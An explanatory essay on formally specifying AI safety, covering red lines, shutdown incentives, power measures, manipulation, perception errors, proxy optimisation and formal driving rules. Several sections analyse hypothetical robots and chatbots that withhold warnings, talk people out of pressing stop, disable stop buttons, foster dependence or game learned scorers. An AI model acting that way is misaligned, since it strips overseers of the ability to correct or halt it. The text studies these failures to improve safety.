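The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests starting from the worst outcomes. He told reporters in Hong Kong that safety is hard to define for general-purpose AI, because such systems can fail in so many different ways. He thinks people can still write down some things they definitely don't want AI systems to do, which he calls behavioural *red lines* (Gu, 2025).

Russell and eight others developed the idea in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They write that a good red line is well defined and measurable, forbids something obviously unacceptable, and applies everywhere. They list nine candidates without endorsing any as law, and they call formal proof the gold standard for showing that software complies. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable"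 red lines by the end of 2026. It gives examples but leaves scientists and diplomats to choose and define the red lines.

The middle column below suggests what a machine could check for some of these lines.

| Red line | What a machine could check | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| No copying itself without permission | The hardware starts only copies with a valid signature. | Whether a retrained or smaller version counts as a copy |
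| No breaking into computers | Nobody gains access without valid credentials. | Whether access counts as a break-in if the system tricked an employee into giving it the password |
| No system that people cannot terminate once they lose meaningful control | The system halts within a stated time of a signal. | What "meaningful control" is |
| No impersonating a human | Every conversation opens with a notice that the speaker is an AI. | Whether the person noticed and understood it |
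| No help with weapons of mass destruction | The system never outputs items on a fixed list. | What counts as help, which depends on what the user already knows |
| No mass manipulation by a system more persuasive than human experts | Limits on how many people the system contacts | What counts as manipulation, and how to measure persuasiveness |

The lines on copying and break-ins come closest to being checkable, because they concern events inside computers. But a proof about credentials applies only to the computer under attack, so it has to be repeated for every computer the AI system might reach.

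Small differences in wording can also change what has to be checked. The World Economic Forum's version forbids a system from copying itself, which hardware can enforce by blocking the copy. The *Global Call* gives the example of forbidding systems *capable* of copying themselves without permission. A system in locked hardware might obey the first rule but break the second, because it could copy itself if someone moved it elsewhere, and no record of its past behaviour can rule out that capability.

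A red line can include numbers and still be hard to check. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, says that companies' own lines are often weak or vague, which makes them easy to reinterpret when the next model arrives. It quotes two of the more exact ones, both about AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold includes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's was a year in which the "effective training compute" of the best model grows about a thousandfold. Applying these thresholds requires someone to decide what counts as a generation, or to estimate how much extra computing power an improvement in algorithms is equivalent to, and the companies have an interest in the answer.

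The *Global Call* reports that loss of control was one of six risks that came up independently in every workshop its organisers held. However, it is harder to agree on a definition of the risk. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks.

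### The system's incentives and power

A robot that has no reason to avoid the stop button is safer than one that would avoid it if the hardware allowed. We can state having no such reason as a condition on a causal model: the robot would choose the same action if its choices could not affect whether the resident presses stop. Researchers call such a robot *indifferent* to the press.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering tea and none if the resident stops it. It has noticed a dripping tap, and the probability that she presses stop is 10 per cent if it keeps quiet and 60 per cent if it mentions the tap. A robot that maximises its expected score keeps quiet, because it then expects 9 points rather than 4. An indifferent robot calculates its score as if the press did not depend on what it says, so it gains nothing by staying silent. But it has no reason to mention the tap either,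 and if speaking takes any effort, it stays silent. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) identifies this gap in methods based on indifference: the system does not try to influence whether a person tells it to stop, but it need not inform that person. Some versions also leave the system free to build other programs that ignore the button.

Power is a different quantity, since a system can have a great deal of it and no wish to use it. Turner, Smith and colleagues defined a measure in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which builds on the same idea as attainable utility preservation, namely how well a system could achieve many different goals:

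POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a possible goal, written as a reward function, and V\*_R(s) is the highest discounted total reward the system could collect from state s if R were its goal. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. E averages over many goals, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

In a simple case, the robot can move to any of *k* situations and must then stay there. If the reward for each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, the formula gives the average value of the highest reward, which is k/(k + 1).

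| The robot's state | Final situations within reach | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1 | 0.50 |
| Running, confined to the flat | 3 | 0.75 |
| Running, with a front-door key and a bank account | 9 | 0.90 |

Turner and his colleagues proved that in many environments, most goals give an optimal agent a reason to keep its options open, which usually means not being switched off. A specification could cap power at, say, 0.8, which would permit the robot in the flat and forbid the one with the bank account. As with impact measures, though, the number depends on how designers divide up the states. If they split "in the kitchen" into three states, the robot in the flat has five final states instead of three, and its power rises to 0.83. It then exceeds the cap even though it can do nothing new.

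The cap also permits manipulation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the resident switches the robot off before it can choose. In the long run, its power is then the average of 0.5 and 0.75, or 0.625. If the robot talks her out of ever pressing the button, its power rises to 0.75, which is still below the cap, and she loses her veto. The designers could add a rule that no single action may raise the robot's power by more than 0.01, but the robot could satisfy that rule and still get the same result by persuading her gradually, with one small remark on each of thirteen evenings.

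The measure does not detect dependence that develops slowly. If the resident forgets how to make tea, the robot can still reach the same situations as before, so its power stays at 0.75.

### Whether the person can give the right instruction

Carey and Everitt include the person in the definition. In their causal model, the system makes a decision, the person then either asks it to shut down or does not, and the system makes a second decision, which affects whether it shuts down. The outcome has a utility U for the person, where zero is a neutral level. A system is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

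- *Obedience:* if the person requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1, and so do any other programs it has created.
- *Vigilance:* the system ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, given the information she has, she would do better on average if it shut down.
- *Caution:* if the system were shut down, the person's expected utility would be at least zero.

They prove that any such system has an expected utility of at least zero for the person. Caution is needed because a system could otherwise make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would be a disaster, and then even a vigilant person would have no reason to ask for a shutdown.

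The paper's running example is a chatbot that tries to prolong conversations. Suppose half of its users gain 1 from continuing and half lose 1, while stopping is worth 0. One version of the chatbot lets users decide and obeys them, so those who gain continue, those who lose stop, and the average payoff is ½. Another version manipulates users into requesting the opposite of what is good for them, then does the opposite of what they request. The outcomes are identical, so a specification based only on outcomes would accept both versions, but the definition rejects the one that manipulates and disobeys users.

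Carey and Everitt explain why this matters by imagining that the user had different wishes. If she wanted only to have her request obeyed, the contrary chatbot would give her −1, which is worse than shutting down. They prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it does at least as well as shutting down under every change of wishes that leaves the user vigilant.

They also conclude that a system that ensures vigilance and is cautious cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This is true only on average, because vigilance depends on what the person knows. Suppose a dangerous gas leak occurs on 1 per cent of days. Letting the robot carry on is worth 1 on a normal day and −20 on a day with a leak, and stopping it is worth 0. If the robot never mentions leaks, carrying on has an expected utility of 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so the resident counts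 as vigilant although she never presses stop. She would have pressed it on the day of the leak if she had known, but the robot still met all three conditions while withholding that information.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that other kinds of manipulation remain possible. A system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person need not object as long as the combined outcome is better for people than a shutdown.

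Caution does restrict dependence, but it may do so late. Suppose the resident's utility without the robot starts at 5 and falls by 1 a year as she loses practice. The condition holds for five years and fails in the sixth, when she has already lost most of her independence. If the designers reset zero each year to how well she would then manage alone, the condition never fails.

A verifier would also need the person's true utility function, since both vigilance and caution depend on it. Carey and Everitt point out that anyone who had this function could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need for a stop button. Checking obedience does not require the utility function, but it does require a definition of "shut down". This is hard to define for a system that runs an electricity network, where cutting the power may be dangerous, or for one that has passed its work to others.

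### Measuring what people can do

Another approach is to measure the power of the people instead of the machine's. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid guessing what anyone actually wants. They consider all the goals that a person might have and estimate, for each goal *g*, the probability V(g) that she would achieve it, given what she knows, the mistakes she tends to make and how others behave. Her power in bits is

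W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

with ζ above 1, typically 2. If she can choose between two results and be sure of getting either, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If she has four possible goals but only an even chance of achieving whichever she picks, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is zero. Reliable choices therefore count for more than unreliable ones.

Suppose the possible goals are different dinners. With the robot's help, the resident can have any of eight, which gives her 3 bits of power. On her own she can cook four, or 2 bits. Five years later, the robot has learned eight more recipes, and she can make only toast on her own. Her measured power has risen to 4 bits, although it would be zero without the robot. A rule that her measured power must never fall would have held throughout.

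Heitzig and Potham's own example of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button shows how this can undermine control. The robot's objective is to keep human power high, and it can disable either button. With the robot's help, the person can achieve the equivalent of 100 goals. At each step, she has a 1 per cent chance of pausing the robot and a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. In most cases the robot does best to leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button, since destruction would permanently deprive her of its help. But if she could achieve only about one goal without the robot, its best policy is to disable both. The robot therefore has more reason to remove her means of stopping it as she becomes more dependent on its help.

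To reduce dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance, at any time, that it will start to act at random or even against human power. This would give it a reason to keep people capable of managing without it. A specification could apply the idea more simply by requiring that the resident's power, calculated with the robot switched off, never fall below 2 bits. In the dinner example, her power would fall below that limit as soon as she could cook only three dinners.

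Manipulation can also raise the measure. In another of their examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate.

| What they do | Chance that each achieves her goal |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | ¾ each |
| Only one cooperates | ⅓ for the one who does, 1 for the other |
| Neither cooperates | ⅙ each |

Exactly one of the two people cooperates if each correctly predicts the other's choice, but both cooperate if the robot convinces each that the other will refuse. Heitzig and Potham combine the two people's power by adding up 1/V² for each person (when ζ is 2) and preferring a smaller total, which heavily penalises low individual power. The total is 9 + 1 = 10 when both people have accurate beliefs, and about 3.6 when the robot has deceived them both. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and how those people actually behave,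 but they are not sure that such manipulation is undesirable, since it occurs only where it increases people's total power. A resident who discovered the deception would probably say that she had lost some control, regardless of how it affected her chances of getting dinner.

A system can also give people power while gaining more for itself. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that opens boxes of switches, most of which have labels that only robots can read. If a box holds ten switches and people can read the labels on four, the robot hands over those four, keeps the other six and opens the next box. A specification meant to preserve the balance of power between people and the robot would have to limit the robot's power as well as protect the people's.

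### When no single step breaks a rule

Manipulation is hard to forbid one statement at a time. If the robot reports every evening on only those rooms where nothing went wrong, every sentence it utters is true. A counterfactual rule could compare the resident's decisions instead:

Press(full account, ω) → Press(robot's account, ω)

The specification could require that, for every way ω the unknowns could turn out, if she would press stop after hearing a full account of the facts, she also presses it after hearing the robot's account. This would cover lies, omissions and flattery without listing forbidden tricks, and it would count the concealed gas leak as a violation.

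Like ARIA's harm formula, though, it relies on a comparison that no trial can observe directly. If 30 people in 100 press the button whichever account they get, the robot may have misled nobody, or it may have talked 30 people out of pressing and frightened 30 others into it. Someone must also write the full account, and the person with the button would learn no more from a 400-page log than from no account at all.

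Even a perfect test of this kind would miss slow manipulation. After a year of soothing conversation with the robot, the resident may no longer care about smoke in the kitchen, and then neither account would make her press. Detecting this would require comparing her with the person she would have become without the robot. People also change their minds for good reasons, so somebody would have to decide which changes count as manipulation.

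Dependence is easier to check, because people can test an ability directly. The designers could require a drill, in which the robot stays on its dock for a day while the resident makes her own tea and meals and telephones her doctor:

G (delivering → days_since_passed_drill ≤ 30)

If she fails, the robot stops its deliveries and helps her practise, and someone else looks after her in the meantime. Checking this rule takes only a clock and an accurate record of the drills. The standard has to stay fixed, as it does for the software updates tested for harm. If the designers allowed a loss of 1 per cent a month relative to the previous drill, she could lose 45 per cent of her abilities in five years without violating the rule. The standard should also leave a margin, since *AI Red Lines* warns that people may pass a point of no return without noticing. The drill covers only the tasks on its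 list, and passing it does not show that she would recognise when to press stop.

Drills are harder to arrange when whole institutions depend on a system. The operators of an electricity network can't switch off its control system for a day to find out whether they could manage without it. They could rehearse on a small part of the network or in a simulation, but the result would depend on how well either represents the whole network.

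## How are the words in a specification tied to the physical world?

A computer can check the drill rule with a clock and a record of past drills. Most rules about people use words that are harder to check. The rule G (d ≥ 0.5) requires the robot to stay at least half a metre from the nearest person, but a computer can't apply it without a way to tell which shapes in the room are people. Designers have four main ways to decide when a word like "person" applies.

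| Way of deciding | Example for the tea robot | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | A thermometer decides whether the tea is too hot. | The reading is off by a degree or two. |
| Proxy | Staying half a metre away stands in for "not hurting anyone". | The robot keeps its distance but leaves a puddle, and the resident slips. |
| Learned classifier | A neural network decides whether a camera image contains a person. | The network misses somebody under a blanket. |
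| Cautious condition | The robot treats everything missing from its floor plan as a person. | The robot stops for a laundry basket. |

Direct measurements are the easiest to use in a proof, because engineers can subtract the instrument's error from the limit. If the thermometer is accurate to within 2 °C, a reading of at most 53 °C guarantees that the tea is at most 55 °C. Engineers can't do this for injury, because no instrument measures it.

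A cautious condition is sufficient for safety without being necessary. The robot could stop whenever its sensors detect something that isn't on the floor plan, so it wouldn't have to recognise people. But it would often stop for no reason, which can be dangerous if it is bringing heart medicine. Some of the cautious conditions that Dalrymple and colleagues mention are far more drastic. One requires that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, a condition that a robot bringing tea could not meet.

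### Learned classifiers

Some robots already rely on neural networks to judge whether predicates are true. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), a model that processes both images and text did this for two real robots, with accuracies of 86.7 and 98.5 per cent, but a single wrong predicate could make a whole plan fail. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) found that such models identify objects much more reliably than relations between them, so they are better at judging "this is a cup" than "the cup is on the table".

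*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes one such error in a simulated household robot that sorts books. A book near the gripper can look as if the robot is holding it, so the software may register the book as already picked up. The opposite error would be worse for the tea robot. While its software wrongly registers the gripper as empty, the rule G (carrying → upright) is vacuous, and the robot can tip the cup without its monitor detecting a violation.

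Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that proofs about controllers usually assume perfect perception. To see what happens without that assumption, suppose engineers have proved that the tea robot stops in time if its detector reports a person in at least one of the last five camera frames before it must brake. The robot can then hit someone only if the detector misses her in all five frames. In tests, the detector missed people in 1 per cent of frames. The risk depends on how the misses are related:

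| How the misses are related | Chance of five misses in one encounter |
|---|---|
| Each frame is independent of the others. | 1 in 10 billion |
| One encounter in 100 is in a dark hall, where the detector misses 50.5 per cent of frames. Elsewhere it misses 0.5 per cent. | About 1 in 3,000 |
| After each miss, the next frame has an even chance of being another miss. | 1 in 1,600 |
| The detector either sees a person in all five frames or in none. | 1 in 100 |

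The miss rate is 1 per cent in every row. With 20 encounters a day, the first row implies less than one failure in a million years, and the last row implies one every five days. If engineers know only the miss rate, the proof guarantees nothing better than the failure rate in the last row. To get the risk below one in a million per encounter without knowing how the misses are related, they would need a detector that misses people in at most one frame in a million.

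The first row is unrealistic because whatever hides a person in one frame usually hides her in the next. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends assuming that successive errors in estimated distance are positively correlated unless there are strong arguments against it. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the vehicle detection rate above about 75 per cent did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. Badithela and colleagues calculate the probability that a car obeys its temporal rules by multiplying the error rates of successive steps, which is correct only if the errors are independent.

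A second detector helps less than one might expect. If two detectors each miss 1 per cent of people and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, trained networks with different data and designs on small sets of images. Even the most diverse networks had an error correlation close to 0.6. With a miss rate *p* and a correlation ρ, the chance that both detectors miss is

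p² + ρ · p(1 − p) = 0.0001 + 0.6 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.006

The second detector would then reduce the misses from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, not to 0.01 per cent. Using different kinds of sensor lowered the correlation further in the experiments, but not enough to justify treating the errors as independent.

Engineers could test directly for runs of five misses, but this takes a lot of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such runs occur in fewer than one encounter in a million, they would need about three million encounters with no such run, according to the formula that Gottschalk and colleagues use. A robot with 20 encounters a day would take about 400 years to collect these, although a fleet of 1,000 robots could do it in five months.

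Another approach is to collect statistics on whole runs instead of single frames. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) combines such statistics with a proof. In the simplest version of the method, engineers record 99 runs, note the largest perception error in each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the next run comes from the same conditions, the probability is at least 95 per cent that its largest error will not exceed the 95th on the list, however strongly the errors within a run are correlated. The proof can then assume that the error stays within that limit. The paper sets separate limits for different situations, since a camera may blur at high speed but not at low speed. The guarantee does not cover a run under different conditions, such as one in a home with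 a toddler when all the recordings came from homes without toddlers.

Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. In an example from Badithela and colleagues, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian on the pavement and must not stop if there isn't. A classifier tuned to miss fewer pedestrians made the car more likely to obey the first rule and less likely to obey the second.

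### Specifying the whole system

Nobody can list all the arrangements of pixels that show a person. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that where a network imitates human perception, a formal specification of its task is very hard to write and perhaps impossible. They recommend a *system-level specification*, which describes the behaviour of the whole vehicle. For an automatic emergency brake, they write:

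G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

The specification requires a moving automated vehicle to stay more than a distance Δ from every object around it. This means the true distance in the world model, not the distance estimated from camera images. The classifier's mistakes therefore violate the specification only if they bring the vehicle too close to something. For example, mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian does no harm if the car brakes for both.

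This approach avoids having to define correct perception, but a proof still needs some description of how perception can fail, such as the chance of five misses in a row. Engineers normally verify a large system by proving that each part meets its specification and then combining the results, but the classifier has no specification. Seshia, Desai and colleagues can work out from the system-level rule which images are worth testing, but this only helps them search for failures.

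Monitors have a related problem, because they can use only the distance that the sensors report. If the tea robot's monitor relies on the same classifier as its controller, both will miss the person under the blanket. A monitor with its own depth sensor might still detect something in the way.

### People as a set of possibilities

The distance rule also depends on what people do, since no controller can keep the robot away from a resident who lunges at it. The condition "AV moving" in the brake formula solves this problem, because the robot can satisfy the rule by stopping before the resident gets too close. Proving that it will stop in time requires information about how she might move.

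Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the proof to cover them all. For the resident, the set might contain every path on which her speed stays below 1.5 metres per second, and defining it doesn't require a theory of why she walks to the window.

Suppose the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second and needs 0.4 seconds to notice her and stop. In that time it covers at most 0.2 m, and she covers at most 0.6 m. To keep half a metre between them until it has stopped, the robot must start braking while the gap is still

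0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.3 m

If the set also includes running at 3 metres per second, the distance rises to 1.9 m, and the robot could hardly move in a small kitchen while she was there. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) warns that over-approximate models like this can produce so many false bug reports that verification becomes useless. A verifier might keep rejecting a good controller because the model includes a resident running through the kitchen. The paper suggests monitoring a proof's assumptions while the system runs. The designers could assume a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and have the robot switch to a backup controller whenever it sees someone move faster.

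A model can combine a set of behaviours with probabilities for the sensors, but the verifier must then use the worst behaviour in the set. In the example of the dark hall, the average chance of five misses was about 1 in 3,000. If the model allows the resident to be in the hall at any time and gives no probability for it, the verifier must instead use the chance of five misses when the resident is in the hall, which is about 3 per cent. The designers can then no longer rely on averages over encounters, and would do better to install a light.

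### Why proxies fail under optimisation

Keeping half a metre away is a proxy for not hurting anyone. The proxy looks reliable to people who have only seen robots that move slowly, but a controller that maximises deliveries may rush past the resident with an open kettle at exactly half a metre. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this problem to *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

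Learned predicates can fail in the same way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which fooled the learned model that was scoring it. A classifier's error rate on ordinary images can therefore understate how often it will be wrong once a controller benefits from its errors.

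*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when optimising an incomplete proxy makes people worse off. In its model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, but the proxy mentions only *J* < *L* of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The following figures are invented to fit these formulas, with zero as the lowest value for each attribute:

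| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising a proxy helps at first and then does damage, so an early test would make the proxy look good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could still reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

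The final state isn't always worse than the start, but their second theorem gives conditions under which it must become arbitrarily bad. Roughly, large enough changes to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are typically enough to meet the first condition.

Skalse and colleagues ask when this danger is absent. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks one policy (way of acting) above another and the true reward ranks them the opposite way. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot always follows a fixed plan.

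The second proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first scores higher on the proxy (0.6 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (0.6 against 1). Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without giving them all the same value.

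A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice, so proxies are often less dangerous than the theorem suggests. Skalse and colleagues say their definition may be too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that no training process would find. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, under which hacking occurs only if the optimised policy is worse than a base policy, such as typical human driving.

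These results concern proxies that a system maximises. A fixed limit such as half a metre is less vulnerable, because the robot gains nothing by going beyond what it requires. But a robot that maximises something else, such as deliveries, still looks for the easiest way to stay within the limit, and may sacrifice whatever the limit leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding the omitted attributes constant would prevent the loss, and impact measures try to do this. They also show that people can keep revising the proxy, which works if the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up.

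### When the world model is wrong

Even if every word in a specification has the right meaning, the world model may predict the wrong events. Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound on the chance that a guarantee holds in reality, (1 − ε)ⁿ, falls quickly over long tasks. If the chance of a model error at each step is ε = 0.0001 and the task takes *n* = 10,000 steps, the bound is

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

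At one step per second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours, so a model that is right 99.99 per cent of the time at each step supports only a 37 per cent guarantee for one morning. A 99 per cent guarantee would require a per-step error rate ε of about one in a million for the morning and about one in three billion for a year.

The formula requires that the chance of an error at each step be at most ε *given that the model has been right so far*. If engineers know only the average error rate per step, the guarantee can be much weaker or much stronger. Errors might be spread out so that every morning contains exactly one. Or they might all occur in one home in 10,000 where the model is always wrong, leaving 99.99 per cent of homes with no errors. Correlation between errors makes it more likely that all five camera frames fail together, but less likely that a long run contains any failure.

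The true probability of a safe morning may also be well above 37 per cent, because many errors do no harm. If the kettle takes ten seconds longer than the model predicts, nobody gets hurt. With over-approximation, many such differences no longer count as errors, since a model that allows the kettle to take anywhere from two to six minutes is wrong less often than one that predicts exactly three. But as with the running resident, the more possibilities the model allows, the fewer actions the verifier will approve.

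Engineers also have to estimate ε, and Zou notes that learned world models often don't include bounds on their own uncertainty. An estimate from ordinary runs may be too low, since an optimised controller can favour actions that look good only because of errors in the model. For example, if the model underestimates how slippery a wet floor is, the controller will choose the short route across it more often than a careful person would. The engineers therefore need to measure ε with the controller they intend to use, and again whenever they retrain it. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build an accurate enough model for open-ended tasks.

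## What has writing formal rules for cars and robots shown?

Driving is the open-ended task with the longest record of formal rules. A car's designers cannot list every situation it may meet, but they can measure most of what matters in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that test drives alone cannot establish safety. Human drivers cause a fatal accident about once per million hours of driving. To show that an automated car is a thousand times safer, its makers would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever they changed the planning software.

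A proof needs a specification, but a car cannot guarantee that it will never be in a collision. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, it cannot stop neighbouring cars from swerving into it, and it can avoid that risk only by staying off the road. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), the specification proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, therefore requires only that the car never *cause* a collision. Jackson and Zave similarly weakened their turnstile requirement, requiring only that the machine itself not prevent entry. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It covers following distance, cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility, and it obliges a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

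### A safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case, the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the follower keeps accelerating until it responds. The calculation uses these quantities:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the follower (rear car) and the leader (front car).
- ρ is the follower's response time, and *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time.
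- b_min is the weakest braking the follower may then apply.
- b_max is the strongest braking the leader is assumed to apply.

Since b_min is smaller than b_max, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. It is therefore enough to compare the distances they travel before stopping. The follower covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² before it responds, by which time its speed is v_r + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *b* from speed *v* needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The smallest safe gap is therefore

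d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Let both cars travel at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h, and take as invented values ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Follower before it responds: 28 + 1 | 29 m |
| Follower while braking from 30 m/s: 900/10 | 90 m |
| Leader while braking from 28 m/s: 784/16 | 49 m |
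| Smallest safe gap: 29 + 90 − 49 | 70 m |

When the gap falls below d_min, the follower has the response time ρ to react. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time.

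Engineers have also checked this part of RSS by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that no collisions occur along the direction of travel. Its method also extends the proof from the model to executable code.

On a motorway, a car applies RSS to each nearby car separately and follows the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. This works only because the RSS definitions never require contradictory actions. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car with a fast driver behind it and a braking car ahead would have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

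### Assumptions about other drivers

The proof about following distance assumes the leader never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. If the leader in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 39 m instead of 49 m. A follower that kept the full 70 m and then did only the required minimum would hit the leader.

Designers could set b_max to infinity, which means treating every car ahead as stationary. The gap would then grow to 119 m, and traffic could hardly flow. This is the same trade-off as with the running resident in the kitchen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the numbers, perhaps with different values for wet roads or for human drivers.

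The duty to avoid accidents that others would cause depends on a further assumption. When another car fails to respond properly, RSS predicts that the other car will keep its current acceleration until it stops, though its driver may do something different. If a manoeuvre would avoid a crash under that prediction without breaking the RSS limits towards anyone else, a car following RSS must carry it out.

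### From traffic law to formulas

RSS starts from common sense about driving, whereas Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich starts from German law. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues write in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that this is difficult because the law uses vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance", while a car's behaviour consists of positions, velocities and accelerations.

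In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalize traffic rules in four steps. They collect the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, restate each rule in plain language that lawyers can check, define the predicates, and combine them into a formula. They also explain that the law is vague because courts have to be able to decide cases even when evidence is missing.

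One of their plain-language rules forbids a car to drive faster than the vehicles in the lanes to its left. Among the exceptions is a left lane with a queue, slow-moving traffic or congestion, which the car may pass at "only slightly higher speed". Leaving out the other exceptions, the formula is:

G (left_of(other, car) ∧ faster(car, other) → (queue(other) ∨ slow_traffic(other) ∨ congestion(other)) ∧ slightly_faster(car, other))

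The temporal operator is the easy part. Somebody also has to replace the vague words with numbers:

| Words in the rule | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|
| Slightly higher speed | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Queue of vehicles | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 60 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | The same, at 30 km/h or less |
| Congestion | The same, at 10 km/h or less |

If the queue on the left moves at 50 km/h, a car on the right may pass it at 69 km/h but not at 71. The numbers also make two of the three traffic conditions redundant, because three vehicles moving at 10 km/h already meet the 60 km/h limit for a queue. A lawyer who approved the sentence would need to see the table to notice this.

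*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) follows Rizaldi in separating *codification*, which gives a rule its logical form, from *concretisation*, which gives its predicates a measurable meaning. Errors can occur in either step. The motorway rules forbid abrupt braking without a reason, and the published definition of "unnecessary braking" has the form "if the car is slowing down, then …". An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so by this definition a car that isn't slowing down is braking unnecessarily. The software evidently checked a different condition, since about 95 per cent of drivers passed.

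### How often people break the formal rules

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their monitor on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from a drone survey of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Stay within the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without a reason | 94.9% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left, with the exceptions | 99.2% |
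| All the rules tested | 36.6% |

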